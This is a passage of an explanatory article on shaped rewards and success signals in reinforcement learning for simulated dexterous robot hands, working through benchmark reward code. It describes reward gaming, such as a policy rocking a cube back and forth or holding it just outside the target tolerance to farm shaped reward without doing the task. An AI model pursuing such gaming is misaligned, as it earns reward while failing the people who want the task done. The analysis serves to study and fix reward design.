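# Shaped rewards and success signals in reinforcement learning for dexterous manipulation

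## What are a shaped reward and a success signal, and why do robot hands get both?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Much of the research on multi-fingered robot hands uses this method, mostly in simulation, where thousands of copies of a hand can be trained at once and dropping an object does no damage.

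Engineers usually write two signals for a dexterous manipulation task. The success signal is a yes-or-no test of whether the object ended up as it should. The shaped reward is a running score built from hand-picked terms, such as how far the object still has to turn. The robot often trains on the shaped reward, and researchers then judge it by the success signal. How well this works depends on how closely the two signals agree.

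### Turning a cube

The usual example is in-hand reorientation. A cube lies in a simulated hand, the computer picks a random target orientation, and the fingers must turn the cube to match it. *ISyHand* (2025), which compares a new robot hand with two existing ones, treats this as the standard in-hand task.

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes an early public version of the task, which illustrates the basic terms. Its simulated hand has 24 joints, 20 of which move independently. Twenty-five times a second, the program receives the *state*, which consists of 61 numbers describing the angle and speed of every joint and the position, orientation and velocity of the cube, plus the target. It responds with an *action*, here 20 joint angles for the hand to move towards. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In practice it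 is a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions, so the hand tries something slightly different each time.

An *episode* is one run from start to finish. In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), which also trained on a plain block, an episode with the block ended when the hand had reached 50 targets in a row, dropped the block, or spent 400 time steps on one target without reaching it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, which is usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and one 500 steps away by less than 0.01. Training changes the policy to increase its expected return.

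The standard algorithm for doing this with simulated hands is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, then compares the rewards that followed each action with what a second network, the value function, had predicted from that state. The difference is the action's *advantage*, A. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the quantity PPO maximises as the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than a fifth does not increase this quantity any further until PPO collects fresh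 episodes. If every episode returns the same number, the value function soon learns to predict that number, every advantage is close to zero, and PPO has almost no basis for preferring one action to another.

### Two signals and two sums

The success signal, r, is 1 when the goal condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the block task of Plappert and colleagues, the block's orientation must be within 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) of the target, and the hardest variant also requires its position to be within 1 cm. Their code instead gives 0 for success and −1 otherwise, which ranks policies in the same order as long as all episodes have the same length.

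The shaped reward, h, provides feedback at every step. OpenAI's had three parts: the reduction in distance to the target since the previous step, 5 points for reaching a target, and −20 for a drop. Many shaped rewards have more terms. *PTLD* (2026), a project on reorientation by touch, combines rotation distance, success bonuses, a bonus for streaks, terms for fingertip contact and for keeping the object centred, and penalties on motion and energy. It also penalises fingers for straying from their starting pose. This penalty has little to do with the goal, but without it the fingers tend to curl into positions from which they cannot recover.

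Each signal has its own expected return. Lee and colleagues, who call r the task reward and h the heuristic reward, define the two as expected discounted sums. Written out term by term, they are

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right], \qquad H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[h_0 + \gamma h_1 + \gamma^2 h_2 + \cdots\right].$$

Here r_0 and h_0 are the values of the two signals at the first step, r_1 and h_1 are their values at the next, and so on. The expectation, E, averages over the episodes that policy π produces. J is the *task return* and H is the *shaped return*. The *heuristic policy*, π_H, is the policy trained on h alone.

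J is close to the success rate, but it gives quick successes more weight than slow ones. If an episode ends at its first success, at step T, J is the average of γ^T, with failures counting as zero. Published benchmark results are mostly success rates or counts of consecutive successes.

### Why success alone teaches slowly

Training on r without writing h is hard, even though it is the obvious choice if people care about J. An untrained hand almost never succeeds, for several reasons that compound.

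The number of joints makes exploration difficult. If each of 20 joints could only bend, straighten or hold still, there would already be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations at every step. Policies normally explore by adding independent random noise to each joint, which mostly makes the fingers jitter. Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) point out in *EigenDEXplore* that this method suits the problem poorly because useful finger motions are highly coordinated and fill only a small part of the space of possible actions.

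Contact makes learning harder. Changing how a finger moves has no effect on the cube until the fingertip touches it, and moving a millimetre further may knock the cube off the palm. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes contacts in this setting as sparse and highly discontinuous, so a learner often has no gradual improvement to follow.

The target is also small. A uniformly random orientation falls within 0.1 radian of a given target about once in 19,000 draws. An episode passes through many orientations, which improves the odds, but a hand moving its fingers at random turns the cube very little before dropping it.

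Suppose an untrained policy succeeds in one episode in 100,000 (an invented figure). Every failure returns 0, so the policy needs about 100,000 episodes, on average, to get the first reward that distinguishes one behaviour from another. At 20 seconds an episode, that is 23 days of continuous practice, and there is a 37% chance that the policy will still not have succeeded by then.

Simulators make such waits much shorter. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a widely used simulation framework, gives a training speed of over 900,000 steps a second for a grasp-and-lift task, with 16,384 copies of the scene running on eight graphics processors. At 25 steps per simulated second, the 23 days come to 50 million steps, which take about a minute at that speed. Odds of one in 100,000 are therefore no longer much of an obstacle in themselves. But the odds multiply when a task needs several unlikely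 things in a row, and at one in a billion the same machine would need more than six days to reach its first success. Even then, the single 1 comes after some 500 actions and doesn't show which of them turned the cube. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Support2Sim*, though with a two-finger gripper instead of a hand. They trained a simulated arm with PPO on four pick-and-place tasks and changed only the reward. One version gave a reward of 1 for success at the final step and nothing else; the other gave staged rewards for approaching, grasping, lifting, carrying and releasing. After three million steps, the success-only policy did not reach the target object in any of the four tasks, even though 40% of training episodes began with the gripper already above the object or holding it. The policy trained with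 staged rewards reached all four objects and lifted a banana in 119 of 128 trials, but neither policy completed any of the tasks. Three million steps is very few (Gupta and colleagues trained their cube-turning policies for two billion), so the result is evidence about how learning starts but little evidence about how well either policy would eventually perform.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern across a broader set of 29 simulated tasks, 24 of them manipulation tasks with a binary success signal. Policies trained on the task reward alone generally ended with a lower task return, J, than policies trained on the shaped reward alone, even though only the first group was trained to maximize J directly.

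Learning from a success signal is not always slow, because the speed depends on the algorithm as well as the signal. Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG, an older algorithm, often learned nothing on the hand tasks. When they added hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever orientation the cube reached, learning improved sharply, and the sparse signal then worked significantly better than a dense one. In 2018 they listed combining hindsight experience replay with PPO as an open problem.

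### What the shaped reward adds, and what it costs

With OpenAI's distance term, the hand gets a reward of 0.1 as soon as the cube moves from 1.2 to 1.1 radians away from its target, even if the cube never reaches it. Two failed episodes now have different returns, so the advantages are nonzero in the first batch, and the reward comes soon after the actions that produced it. *DenseReward* (2026) pairs a simulator's success test with a dense reward learned from data, and describes a sensible division of labour in which the sparse signal keeps the objective tied to success and the dense one assigns credit to the states in between. Much of the work on hands leaves the sparse signal out of training or includes it only as a bonus inside h.

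The drawback is that training now maximises H, which is only a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the objective because it is easier to improve. Maximising a proxy can lead to a worse policy even when the policy does nothing that looks like cheating. Plappert and colleagues note that the best way to turn an object may be to grasp it firmly before rotating it, but a reward for closeness to the target encourages the policy to start rotating immediately.

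### Gaming, over-optimisation and getting stuck

Sometimes the proxy fails more blatantly. Imagine a careless version of the distance term that pays for every reduction in distance and charges nothing for an increase. A hand that rocks the cube back and forth by 0.1 radian collects 0.1 on every second step, or 20 points over 400 steps. A hand that turns the cube 1.5 radians to its target and ends the episode collects 1.5 plus the bonus of 5. Leaving discounting aside, rocking wins by a factor of three. This is *gaming*, or reward hacking: earning a high shaped return by behaviour that does not do the intended task. (OpenAI's actual term subtracts the return journey, so rocking earns roughly nothing.)

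*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training keeps raising H while J stalls or falls. Early in training, H and J tend to rise together, since a hand that cannot bring the cube closer to the target cannot succeed either. Past some point they may diverge, either through gaming or because the policy gives up a few successes to reduce a penalty for large movements.

A policy can also fail because it has not yet tried the behaviour that would earn more reward. From the success rate alone, this looks just like gaming. The banana policy of Chopra and colleagues probably got stuck this way. Their staged reward gave 5 to 5.9 for lifting, 6 to 7 for carrying and 10 for success, before penalties and scaling, so an arm that held up the banana and went no further received less shaped reward than it could have. They did not test this explanation, but the reward values fit a stalled search much better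 than an exploit.

Holding the reward fixed while changing how the policy explores can show whether exploration is the problem. Gupta and colleagues did this by adding random motions along directions in which human fingers move together. On cube reorientation with the four-fingered Allegro hand, the average number of consecutive successes rose from 8.8 to 12.3. In another test, the reward measured only how closely a box followed a demonstrated motion. With ordinary noise, the Allegro hand never touched the box in the run they show. Coordinated noise raised tracking accuracy from 0.46 to 0.80 on their scale. Each test used the same reward for both kinds of noise, so the weaker results came from poorer exploration.

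Exploration matters much more for some tasks than for others. When Liu and colleagues added a bonus for touching new parts of an object with new fingers, success at retrieving an object from a walled space rose from 0% to 88%. Success at in-hand reorientation rose from 78% to 86%, which is less than the spread between training runs, perhaps because the cube starts in the hand, so the robot doesn't have to learn to make first contact.

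A shaped reward can itself cause a policy to get stuck. *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* (2026) warns that heavily engineered dense rewards, such as distances for individual fingertips, often trap policies in local minima, where every small change in behaviour lowers the score although a quite different behaviour would raise it. This is bad reward design, but it differs from gaming and needs a different remedy. One way to tell them apart is to take an example of the task done properly, even a scripted one, and score it with h. If it earns more than the trained policy does, the search has failed, and better exploration or more training should help. If it earns less, the reward is at fault, and a stronger optimiser will only move the policy further from the task. Everyone who trains hands this way needs to know when raising H raises J, and what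 they can do when it does not.

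## How do simulated benchmarks write the two signals?

A benchmark is a set of ready-made tasks for comparing algorithms. Its reward code determines what h rewards and what r counts. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes an NVIDIA simulator that runs both the physics and the training on one graphics processor. Its tasks include turning a cube with the five-fingered Shadow Hand or the four-fingered Allegro Hand. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a second benchmark, Bi-DexHands, built on Isaac Gym. In Bi-DexHands, two Shadow Hands catch, stack, pour and open things. The tasks are modelled on the skills of small children, from pushing a block (5 to 6 months) to catching a ball underarm (48 months).

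Lee and colleagues took tasks from both benchmarks and printed the reward code for each in an appendix. Every function returns a `heuristic_reward` and a `task_reward`, so readers can compare h and r side by side. The experiments cover 20 Bi-DexHands tasks, but the appendix has code for 22. The extra two are probably Spin and UpsideDown, which look like one-handed tasks.

### Four tasks, term by term

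In FrankaCabinet, a robot arm with a two-finger gripper pulls open a drawer. There is no hand in this task, but its reward uses nearly every device found in the hand tasks. Let d be the distance from the gripper to the drawer handle and x the distance the drawer has slid out, both in metres. The shaped reward adds up six terms at every step:

- Distance: 1/(1 + d²)², which doubles when the gripper is within 2 cm of the handle.
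- Alignment: between −1 and 1, depending on how well the gripper's axes line up with the drawer's.
- Handle: 0.5 when one finger is above the handle and the other below it.
- Finger distance: up to 0.08 for closing the fingers on the handle, once they are on either side of it.
- Opening: x, or 1.5x when the fingers are around the handle.
- Action: minus the sum of the squared actions, which discourages large movements.

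Each term has its own weight, stored in a configuration file. No formula derives the weights from the task. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked *How to calculate the value of “reward_scale”*. Someone who said they were unsure replied that the relative sizes matter and that one should tune them by experience and simulation results.

The code adds several bonuses to the weighted sum. The arm earns 0.5 per step once the drawer is open by more than 1 cm, another 0.5 beyond 20 cm and another 1 beyond 39 cm, but the last two require the fingers to be around the handle. If either finger goes too far behind the handle, a reward of −1 replaces the whole total. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to prevent "bad style".

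The success signal is much shorter, with r equal to 1 when x exceeds 0.39 m and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on how the drawer was opened, so an arm that hooks a finger behind the handle and drags can succeed while receiving a shaped reward of −1 per step.

AllegroHand is the cube-turning task. Leaving out bonuses and penalties for particular events, its shaped reward is

$$h = -w_1 d + \frac{w_2}{|\theta| + \varepsilon} - w_3 \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

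where d is now the distance of the cube from its intended place in the hand, θ is the angle still to turn, a is the list of joint commands and the w's are weights. The small constant ε keeps the middle term finite. With w₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, chosen for illustration, that term pays 0.3 per step at half a turn from the target, 0.9 at 1 radian, 5 at 0.1 radian and 10 at a perfect match. Most of the available reward therefore lies in the last fraction of a radian.

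The hand also receives a success bonus when θ falls within the success tolerance, and the code includes a penalty for dropping the cube. For example, MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose*, a version of the task for another simulator, gives a bonus of 2 for coming within 0.1 radian, uses an action weight of 0.0002, and ends the episode when the cube is 24 cm from its intended position. Its drop penalty is zero, so the only effect of a drop on the hand's reward is to end the episode before it can receive more.

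In AllegroHand, the success signal r is 1 when the cube's rotation error θ is within the tolerance. The cube's position affects the shaped reward h but not r, whereas success in the hardest block task of Plappert and colleagues required the correct position as well as the correct rotation. After each success the environment draws a new target, so the sum of r over an episode is roughly the number of targets reached.

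That number means little without the tolerance. *Isaac Gym* has results for the Shadow Hand at both 0.4 and 0.1 radian, and the main ones, such as 37 consecutive successes, use the looser tolerance of 0.4. A random orientation is more than 60 times as likely to fall within 0.4 radian of a target as within 0.1.

For the Shadow Hand task, the appendix of Lee and colleagues computes the rotation term but leaves it out of the sum, so the printed reward gives no guidance on turning the cube until the hand reaches the target. This is almost certainly an error in the listing, because the comment above the sum still includes orientation alignment and *Isaac Gym* describes the Allegro reward as the same as the Shadow Hand's. If the experiments did run without the term, the policy trained on h alone was at a disadvantage on that task.

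ShadowHandOver has one hand pass an object to the other. The main part of its shaped reward is a single expression,

$$h = e^{-0.2(\beta d + \theta)},$$

where d is the object's distance from its target position, θ is its rotation error and β is a weight. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and shrinks towards 0 as either error grows. One radian of rotation error costs as much as 1/β metres of position error. Dropping the object brings a separate penalty. The success signal ignores rotation altogether: r is 1 whenever the object is within 3 cm of the target position.

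This function also gives a success bonus, but only when the distance is zero or less. A simulated object almost never matches its target exactly, so the hands effectively never earn the bonus. The same condition controls when the environment draws a new target, so the target stays where it is, and an object resting there satisfies the success test at every step.

If this is a bug, it probably came from copying code from the cube-turning task. The comment above the bonus describes an orientation tolerance, which belongs to that task, and the function takes the task's settings as inputs, including some it never uses.

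In ShadowHandKettle, one hand holds a kettle and the other a bucket. This appears to be the pouring task in the list of Chen and colleagues. Let R be the sum of the distances from the right hand's five fingertips to the kettle handle, L the same sum for the left hand and the bucket handle, and s the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket handle. Then

$$h = 1 - R - L + U, \qquad U = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 2s & \text{if } R < 0.7 \text{ and } L < 0.7, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

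Because of the condition on U, the position of the spout has no effect on h until both hands are near their handles. This condition is loose, since a sum of 0.7 m allows the fingertips to be 14 cm away on average. The success signal r is 1 when s is at most 5 cm. Neither signal measures whether the kettle tilts or involves any water. There is no success bonus, so moving the spout from 6 cm to 5 cm away raises U only from 0.38 to 0.40, while r goes from 0 to 1.

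| Task | Terms in the shaped reward | Success bonus inside it | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrankaCabinet | Distance to handle, alignment, fingers around handle, finger distance, drawer opening, action penalty | Yes, at every step, if the fingers are around the handle | Drawer open by more than 0.39 m |
| AllegroHand | Cube position, rotation error, action penalty, drop penalty | Yes, for each target | Rotation error within the tolerance |
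| ShadowHandOver | Position and rotation error in one exponential, drop penalty | Written, but needs a distance of exactly zero | Object within 3 cm of target |
| ShadowHandKettle | Fingertips to both handles, spout to bucket (gated) | No | Spout within 5 cm of bucket handle |

### How much of the success signal is already in the shaped reward?

The four Isaac Gym manipulation tasks all include a success bonus in the shaped reward h. FrankaCubeStack, where the arm puts one cube on another, goes furthest by including the complete success test. The upper cube must be aligned with the lower one, within 2 cm of the right height, and more than 4 cm from the gripper, so the arm has to let go, which FrankaCabinet never requires. When all three conditions are met, a fixed reward replaces the terms for approaching, lifting and aligning.

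A policy trained on h alone in these tasks therefore already learns partly from success. Adding r to such a reward mostly changes the size of an existing bonus, and whether that helps depends on how large the bonus was originally.

In Bi-DexHands, by contrast, only one of the 20 two-handed tasks, ReOrientation, in which the hands turn two objects, has a success bonus that they can realistically earn. The bonus in ShadowHandOver is unreachable. BlockStack derives its success test from the shaped reward. Once both blocks are within 7 cm of their places, the reward includes a term worth up to 2.5 for how close the upper block is to the right height. The code counts a success when that term reaches 1, which works out to a height error of at most 3 cm. The remaining 17 tasks have no bonus, though the comments in most of them mention one.

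Fourteen of the 20 tasks follow the general pattern of the kettle, with one reward term for getting the fingers or hands to the object and another for moving it. In eleven of them, a gate controls the second term. In the other three, PushBlock, GraspAndPlace and Switch, the agent gets the movement reward whatever causes the object to move.

Each success test in these tasks is a threshold on a single measurement, and some of the thresholds are generous. Swinging a cup counts as a success if the cup ends within 0.785 radian (45 degrees) of the target, and removing a bottle cap counts at 3 cm of separation. Placing one object into another counts when the two are within 20 cm. The door-opening and door-closing tasks use the same threshold of half a metre between the two handles, with opening requiring at least that distance and closing at most that distance.

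Lee and colleagues describe r as binary for all the manipulation tasks, but their code has two exceptions. PushBlock gives 0.5 for each of two blocks within 10 cm of its target, and ReOrientation gives 0.5 for each of two objects within 0.1 radian. The same task return can therefore come from finishing the whole task some of the time or half of it every time. TwoCatchUnderarm also has two objects, but its r is 1 when their distances from target add up to no more than 6 cm, and 0 otherwise. One object can therefore be 5 cm from its target if the other is within 1 cm.

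### Success once, or success at every step

Most of the Bi-DexHands functions record success in a variable called `successes` as well as in r. This variable starts at 0, changes to 1 the first time the object meets the goal condition, and stays at 1. The signal r is 1 at every step where the condition holds. FrankaCabinet works the same way. `successes` records whether the robot ever reached the goal, while r also depends on when it got there and how long it stayed.

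The difference can be large. Consider a 500-step episode with γ = 0.99, in which the arm opens the drawer at step 100 and holds it open to the end. The task return is

$$J = \gamma^{100} + \gamma^{101} + \cdots + \gamma^{499} = \frac{\gamma^{100} - \gamma^{500}}{1 - \gamma} \approx 35.9.$$

If the drawer slides shut again after ten steps, J is about 3.5. If the arm opens the drawer only at step 300 and then holds it open, J is about 4.2. Each of the three episodes counts as one success.

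Training on r therefore rewards speed and holding still, which is often desirable. It also means that published task returns are not success rates. Lee and colleagues report a normalised score,

$$\frac{J_X - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{H-only}} - J_{\text{random}}},$$

which is 0 for a random policy and 1 for the heuristic policy. In the drawer example, suppose that the heuristic policy always opens the drawer at step 300, another policy always opens it at step 100, and a random one never does. The second policy scores more than 8, yet both succeed every time. Without discounting, the score would be 2. A score below 1 can likewise mean fewer successes or just slower ones.

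In the cube-turning tasks, the environment replaces the target after each success, so holding still earns nothing extra from r. The sum of r therefore measures time at the goal in one task and the number of goals reached in another. *Isaac Gym* reports "consecutive successes", which the code printed by Lee and colleagues calculates as a running average of the number of targets reached per finished episode.

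When a task has two parts, the one-time record can depend on which part is finished first. In PushBlock, the code records a score once the left block arrives, giving 1 if the right block is also in place and 0.5 if it is not. The record cannot change after that, so a policy that gets the left block into place just before the right one scores 0.5 for the episode, but would score 1 if the right block arrived first. The signal r is 1 per step once both blocks are in place, regardless of order. ReOrientation has a different mismatch. When either object is aligned, its counter goes up by a full point and the hands get the full bonus, but r is only 0.5.

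A stricter test requires the robot to hold the object at the goal for some time. *Cyclops Reorient*, a set of reorientation experiments with different reward weights, requires the object to stay within 0.2 radian of the target for five steps. An object that spins through the target orientation without stopping would fail this test but pass a momentary one with the same tolerance. None of the success tests that Lee and colleagues print includes a hold or a speed limit.

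### What other benchmarks train on and report

Some benchmarks include the shaped reward in the task, some offer it as an option, and others leave each researcher to write one.

| Benchmark | Usual training signal | Usual measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym cube tasks | Shaped reward with a success bonus | Shaped return and consecutive successes |
| Bi-DexHands | Shaped reward | Shaped return; the code also records successes |
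| Lee and colleagues' versions of both | Shaped reward, success signal, or both | Normalised task return |
| Gymnasium-Robotics hand tasks | Sparse or dense reward, chosen by the user | Success rate |
| ManiSkill | Dense reward, with a sparse option | Success at any point and success at the end |
| Meta-World | Dense reward | Success rate |
| Isaac Lab | Weighted sum of reward terms | Return, plus whatever success measure the task defines |

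Chen and colleagues define the objective in Bi-DexHands as the expected sum of rewards and don't mention success separately. Improbable AI's *hepo*, the code released with the paper of Lee and colleagues, has a setting for training on the success signal, the shaped reward, or both. It logs the average task reward in every case, so performance is measured the same way whichever signal is used for training. Comparing shaped rewards fairly requires a common measure like this, because the return under one *h* is a poor measure of a policy trained on another.

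Gymnasium-Robotics is the maintained version of the tasks that Plappert and colleagues introduced. Besides turning blocks, eggs and pens, it includes Farama's *Reach*, in which a Shadow Hand must move its fingertips to given positions, with no object involved. Each task has a sparse reward, which keeps the original −1 and 0, and a dense reward, which is the negative distance to the goal. For objects, this distance is ten times the position error in metres plus the rotation error in radians, because the rotation error would otherwise dominate. There are no gates, bonuses or penalties for effort.

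Both forms are computed from the same distances, so an object that matches its target perfectly gets the best possible score from each. They can still disagree before the object reaches its target, as in the example of a hand that should grasp an object firmly before turning it. The dense form is simple, but it gives no help with reaching or gripping, which is the main purpose of the Bi-DexHands rewards.

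ManiSkill, a benchmark with a wide range of robot tasks, separates the signals more formally. Every task has an evaluation function that determines success, and sometimes failure, and the user selects a reward mode. The sparse mode gives 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The dense mode uses a hand-written reward, and a normalised version divides that reward by its maximum so that tasks have similar scales. For reinforcement learning, ManiSkill reports both whether the robot succeeded at any point in an episode and whether it was succeeding at the end. The difference shows how often policies reach a goal and then lose it, which can't be determined from Bi-DexHands' single record.

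In-hand rotation also has a different goal in ManiSkill, where the hand must keep turning an object around an axis until it has turned far enough in total, rather than match a target orientation. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.dexterity.rotate_single_object_in_hand*, the easier levels always use the vertical axis and the harder ones pick one of three axes at random. A policy could do well at this task without being able to stop at a particular angle, so its success rates are not comparable with those on target-orientation tasks.

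Meta-World consists of 50 tasks for a simulated arm with a two-finger gripper, such as opening a window or pressing a button. It has no robot hands, but Chen and colleagues based the multi-task part of Bi-DexHands on its layout. Researchers train on Meta-World's dense rewards and report success rates, which for several years hid a change in the rewards. The maintainers had rewritten them between versions, putting them on a common scale from 0 to 10, but papers kept comparing success rates across the two versions. Those rates were not comparable, because the shaped reward affects how hard it is to learn to succeed at a task. Meta-World+, the 2025 revision, documents the change and lets users choose either set of rewards.

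Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, builds a task's reward from a list of weighted terms. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* provides common functions that users can configure as terms. Isaac Lab's cube-turning task includes a success bonus among its terms and logs consecutive successes, but the framework has no single definition of success for all tasks, so anyone who builds a new task has to write a success test as well as the reward.

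The framework also changes how reward accumulates. In *Isaac Gym*, the standard Shadow Hand task runs at 60 actions a second and the Allegro task at 20. A rotation term with the same weight in both adds three times as much reward per second on the Shadow Hand, while a one-off success bonus stays the same, so the rotation term counts for more relative to the bonus. In its standard setup, Isaac Lab multiplies each term by the length of a time step. This removes the difference for terms given at every step, but it shrinks a one-off bonus as the steps get shorter, so the designer has to raise the bonus's weight to compensate.

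## Where does the shaped reward prefer failure to success?

Engineers write h and r separately, so the two can rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders, with a failure earning more shaped reward than a success. The code that Lee and colleagues printed is detailed enough to work out where this happens. The calculations below use that code and the documentation of two benchmarks. They show which behaviour would earn more, not whether any trained policy behaved that way. Users can edit some of the weights in configuration files, so the values assumed here for those weights are examples, and the conclusions often depend on them.

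### Rotation that the success test ignores

In ShadowHandOver, the passing task, the shaped reward is exp(−0.2(βd + θ)) for an object at distance d from its target with rotation error θ, while success only requires d to be at most 3 cm. Assume that the weight β is 50 and compare two catches:

| Catch | Distance | Rotation error | h per step | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close enough, but half a turn out | 2 cm | π | 0.44 | 1 |
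| Correctly rotated, but too far away | 4 cm | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The exponent is −0.2(1 + 3.14) = −0.83 for the successful catch and −0.2(2 + 0) = −0.4 for the failed one. The failed catch therefore earns about 1.5 times as much reward as the successful one at every step the object stays there.

Only the sum βd + θ matters to this reward, so a failure outscores a success whenever

$$\beta\,(d_{\text{fail}} - d_{\text{success}}) < \theta_{\text{success}} - \theta_{\text{fail}}.$$

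This holds for the two catches in the table at any β below π/0.02, or about 157. At β = 50, one radian of rotation error lowers the reward as much as 2 cm of position error. An object at exactly the right position but half a turn out therefore gets a lower reward than a correctly rotated object anywhere within 6.3 cm of that position.

Raising β reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it. If the two catches were 2.9 cm and 3.1 cm from the target, β would have to exceed about 1,570 to avoid it. A large β also removes the guidance the shaped reward is meant to provide. With no rotation error, moving an object from 30 cm to 29 cm away raises h by about 0.005 when β = 50, but by only 0.00003 when β = 157.

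Three other catching tasks use the same formula and the same 3 cm test. In one of them, TwoCatchUnderarm, the hands swap two objects and the reward adds one exponential for each object. This sum can reward a failure more than a success, and a larger β makes the problem worse. If both objects land 2 cm from their targets and half a turn from their target orientations, the hands succeed and earn 0.87 per step at β = 50. If one object lands perfectly and the other never leaves its first hand, they fail but earn slightly more than 1. (This may be hard in practice, since one hand would have to hold both objects.) The success earns more than the failure only if β is below about 16, but the single-object comparison needs a β above 157.

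A success bonus that the hands can earn would be a better remedy. Apart from the drop penalty, h in ShadowHandOver lies between 0 and 1, so a bonus of more than 1 for every step within 3 cm would make every success score higher than every failure. Another option is to remove rotation from h. But if people want the object to arrive in the right orientation, the success test needs to change instead.

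### Waiting just outside the tolerance

A success bonus can create a different problem if success also brings a new target, as it does in AllegroHand, the cube-turning task. The task's rotation term is w₂/(θ + ε), and MotrixLab documents w₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1 for its own version. With those values and a tolerance of 0.1 radian, a hand that holds the cube just outside the tolerance earns about 1/0.2 = 5 per step from this term.

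Suppose that turning the cube a little further earns a bonus of 250, an assumed figure for Isaac Gym. The environment then draws a new target, which for a random orientation is about 2.2 radians away on average. If the cube turns towards it at an even pace, the rotation term averages

$$\frac{\ln(2.3/0.2)}{2.1} \approx 1.2$$

per step on the way. Rounding this to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

If each target takes N steps to reach, waiting for N steps earns 5N, while taking the bonus and then turning the cube to the next target earns 250 + N. Waiting therefore earns more when 4N is greater than 250, that is, when each target takes more than about 62 steps.

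Discounting changes the answer, because the bonus comes immediately while the reward for waiting arrives a little at a time. With a discount factor γ, waiting wins when

$$4\,(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{N-1}) = \frac{4\,(1 - \gamma^N)}{1 - \gamma} > 250.$$

At γ = 0.99 this requires γ^N to be below 0.375, so N must be more than about 98.

Placing the bonus at the end of the N steps is an easy mistake, and it gives 48 steps instead because the condition becomes 400(1 − γ^N) > 250γ^N. That condition compares a hand that has just received a new target with one already waiting beside an old target. When targets take between 48 and 98 steps, a success leaves the hand with less discounted future reward than waiting would, but the bonus more than makes up the difference.

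In Isaac Gym, 98 steps last about 1.6 seconds for the Shadow Hand. They last longer for the Allegro Hand, which acts less often. With the same reward weights, a slow policy could therefore earn more by waiting on the Shadow Hand but by succeeding on the Allegro Hand.

The result also depends on how precisely the hand can hold the cube. PPO adds random noise to the actions during training, so a cube held right at the edge would often slip inside the tolerance. A wider margin is safer but pays less:

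| Rotation error while waiting | Reward per step | Waiting wins above, no discounting | Waiting wins above, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radian | 5 | 62 steps | 98 steps |
| 0.15 radian | 4 | 83 steps | 178 steps |
| 0.2 radian | 3.3 | 107 steps | Never |

"Never" appears in the last row because the extra 2.3 per step, discounted over an infinite future, is worth at most 233, which is less than the bonus. At the edge of the tolerance, waiting adds 4 per step, worth at most 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400, so with a bonus above 400, success gives the higher return however long the next target takes.

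A looser tolerance also helps. Waiting outside a tolerance of 0.4 radian earns a reward of at most 2 per step, which at γ = 0.99 never adds up to more than a bonus of 250. Isaac Gym's main Shadow Hand policies were trained with this looser tolerance, and they were clearly not waiting.

If the bonus were 2 instead of 250 and each success still brought a new target, waiting just outside the tolerance would earn more than succeeding, because reaching a target always takes more than half a step. MotrixLab does use a bonus of 2, but according to its documentation, the target stays the same after a success, and a counter goes up each time the cube is within the tolerance. A cube inside the tolerance therefore earns between 7 and 12 per step, compared with 5 just outside, so the reward does not favor waiting outside.

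The shaped reward again prefers failure when the counter reaches 50, because the episode then ends. At 100 actions a second, this can happen after half a second at the target, in an episode that could have lasted ten seconds. Holding the cube perfectly still for those 50 steps earns 600, while a hand that arrives at step 200 and waits just outside the target for the remaining 800 steps earns 4,000. Discounting at 0.99 brings the totals much closer, to about 474 and 500, but waiting outside still earns more.

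A more effective policy would collect most of the bonuses without ending the episode. If the counter resets whenever the cube leaves the tolerance, the hand could move it outside once every 50 steps and earn nearly 12 per step throughout. If the counter keeps its total, the hand could hold the cube within the tolerance for 49 steps and just outside it for the rest of the episode. Both policies pass the orientation test many times and fail only the stricter test of completing the 50 counts, so whether the reward conflicts with success depends on which test defines success.

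Rewarding progress toward the goal instead of closeness to it removes the incentive to wait. OpenAI's distance term works this way, so it is zero when the cube stays still. Potential-based shaping formalizes a similar idea.

### Gates that charge for getting closer

Eleven of the Bi-DexHands tasks use gates to stop the hands from earning the reward for moving an object unless they take hold of it. But some gated terms can be negative, and when they are, coming close enough to open the gate lowers the reward.

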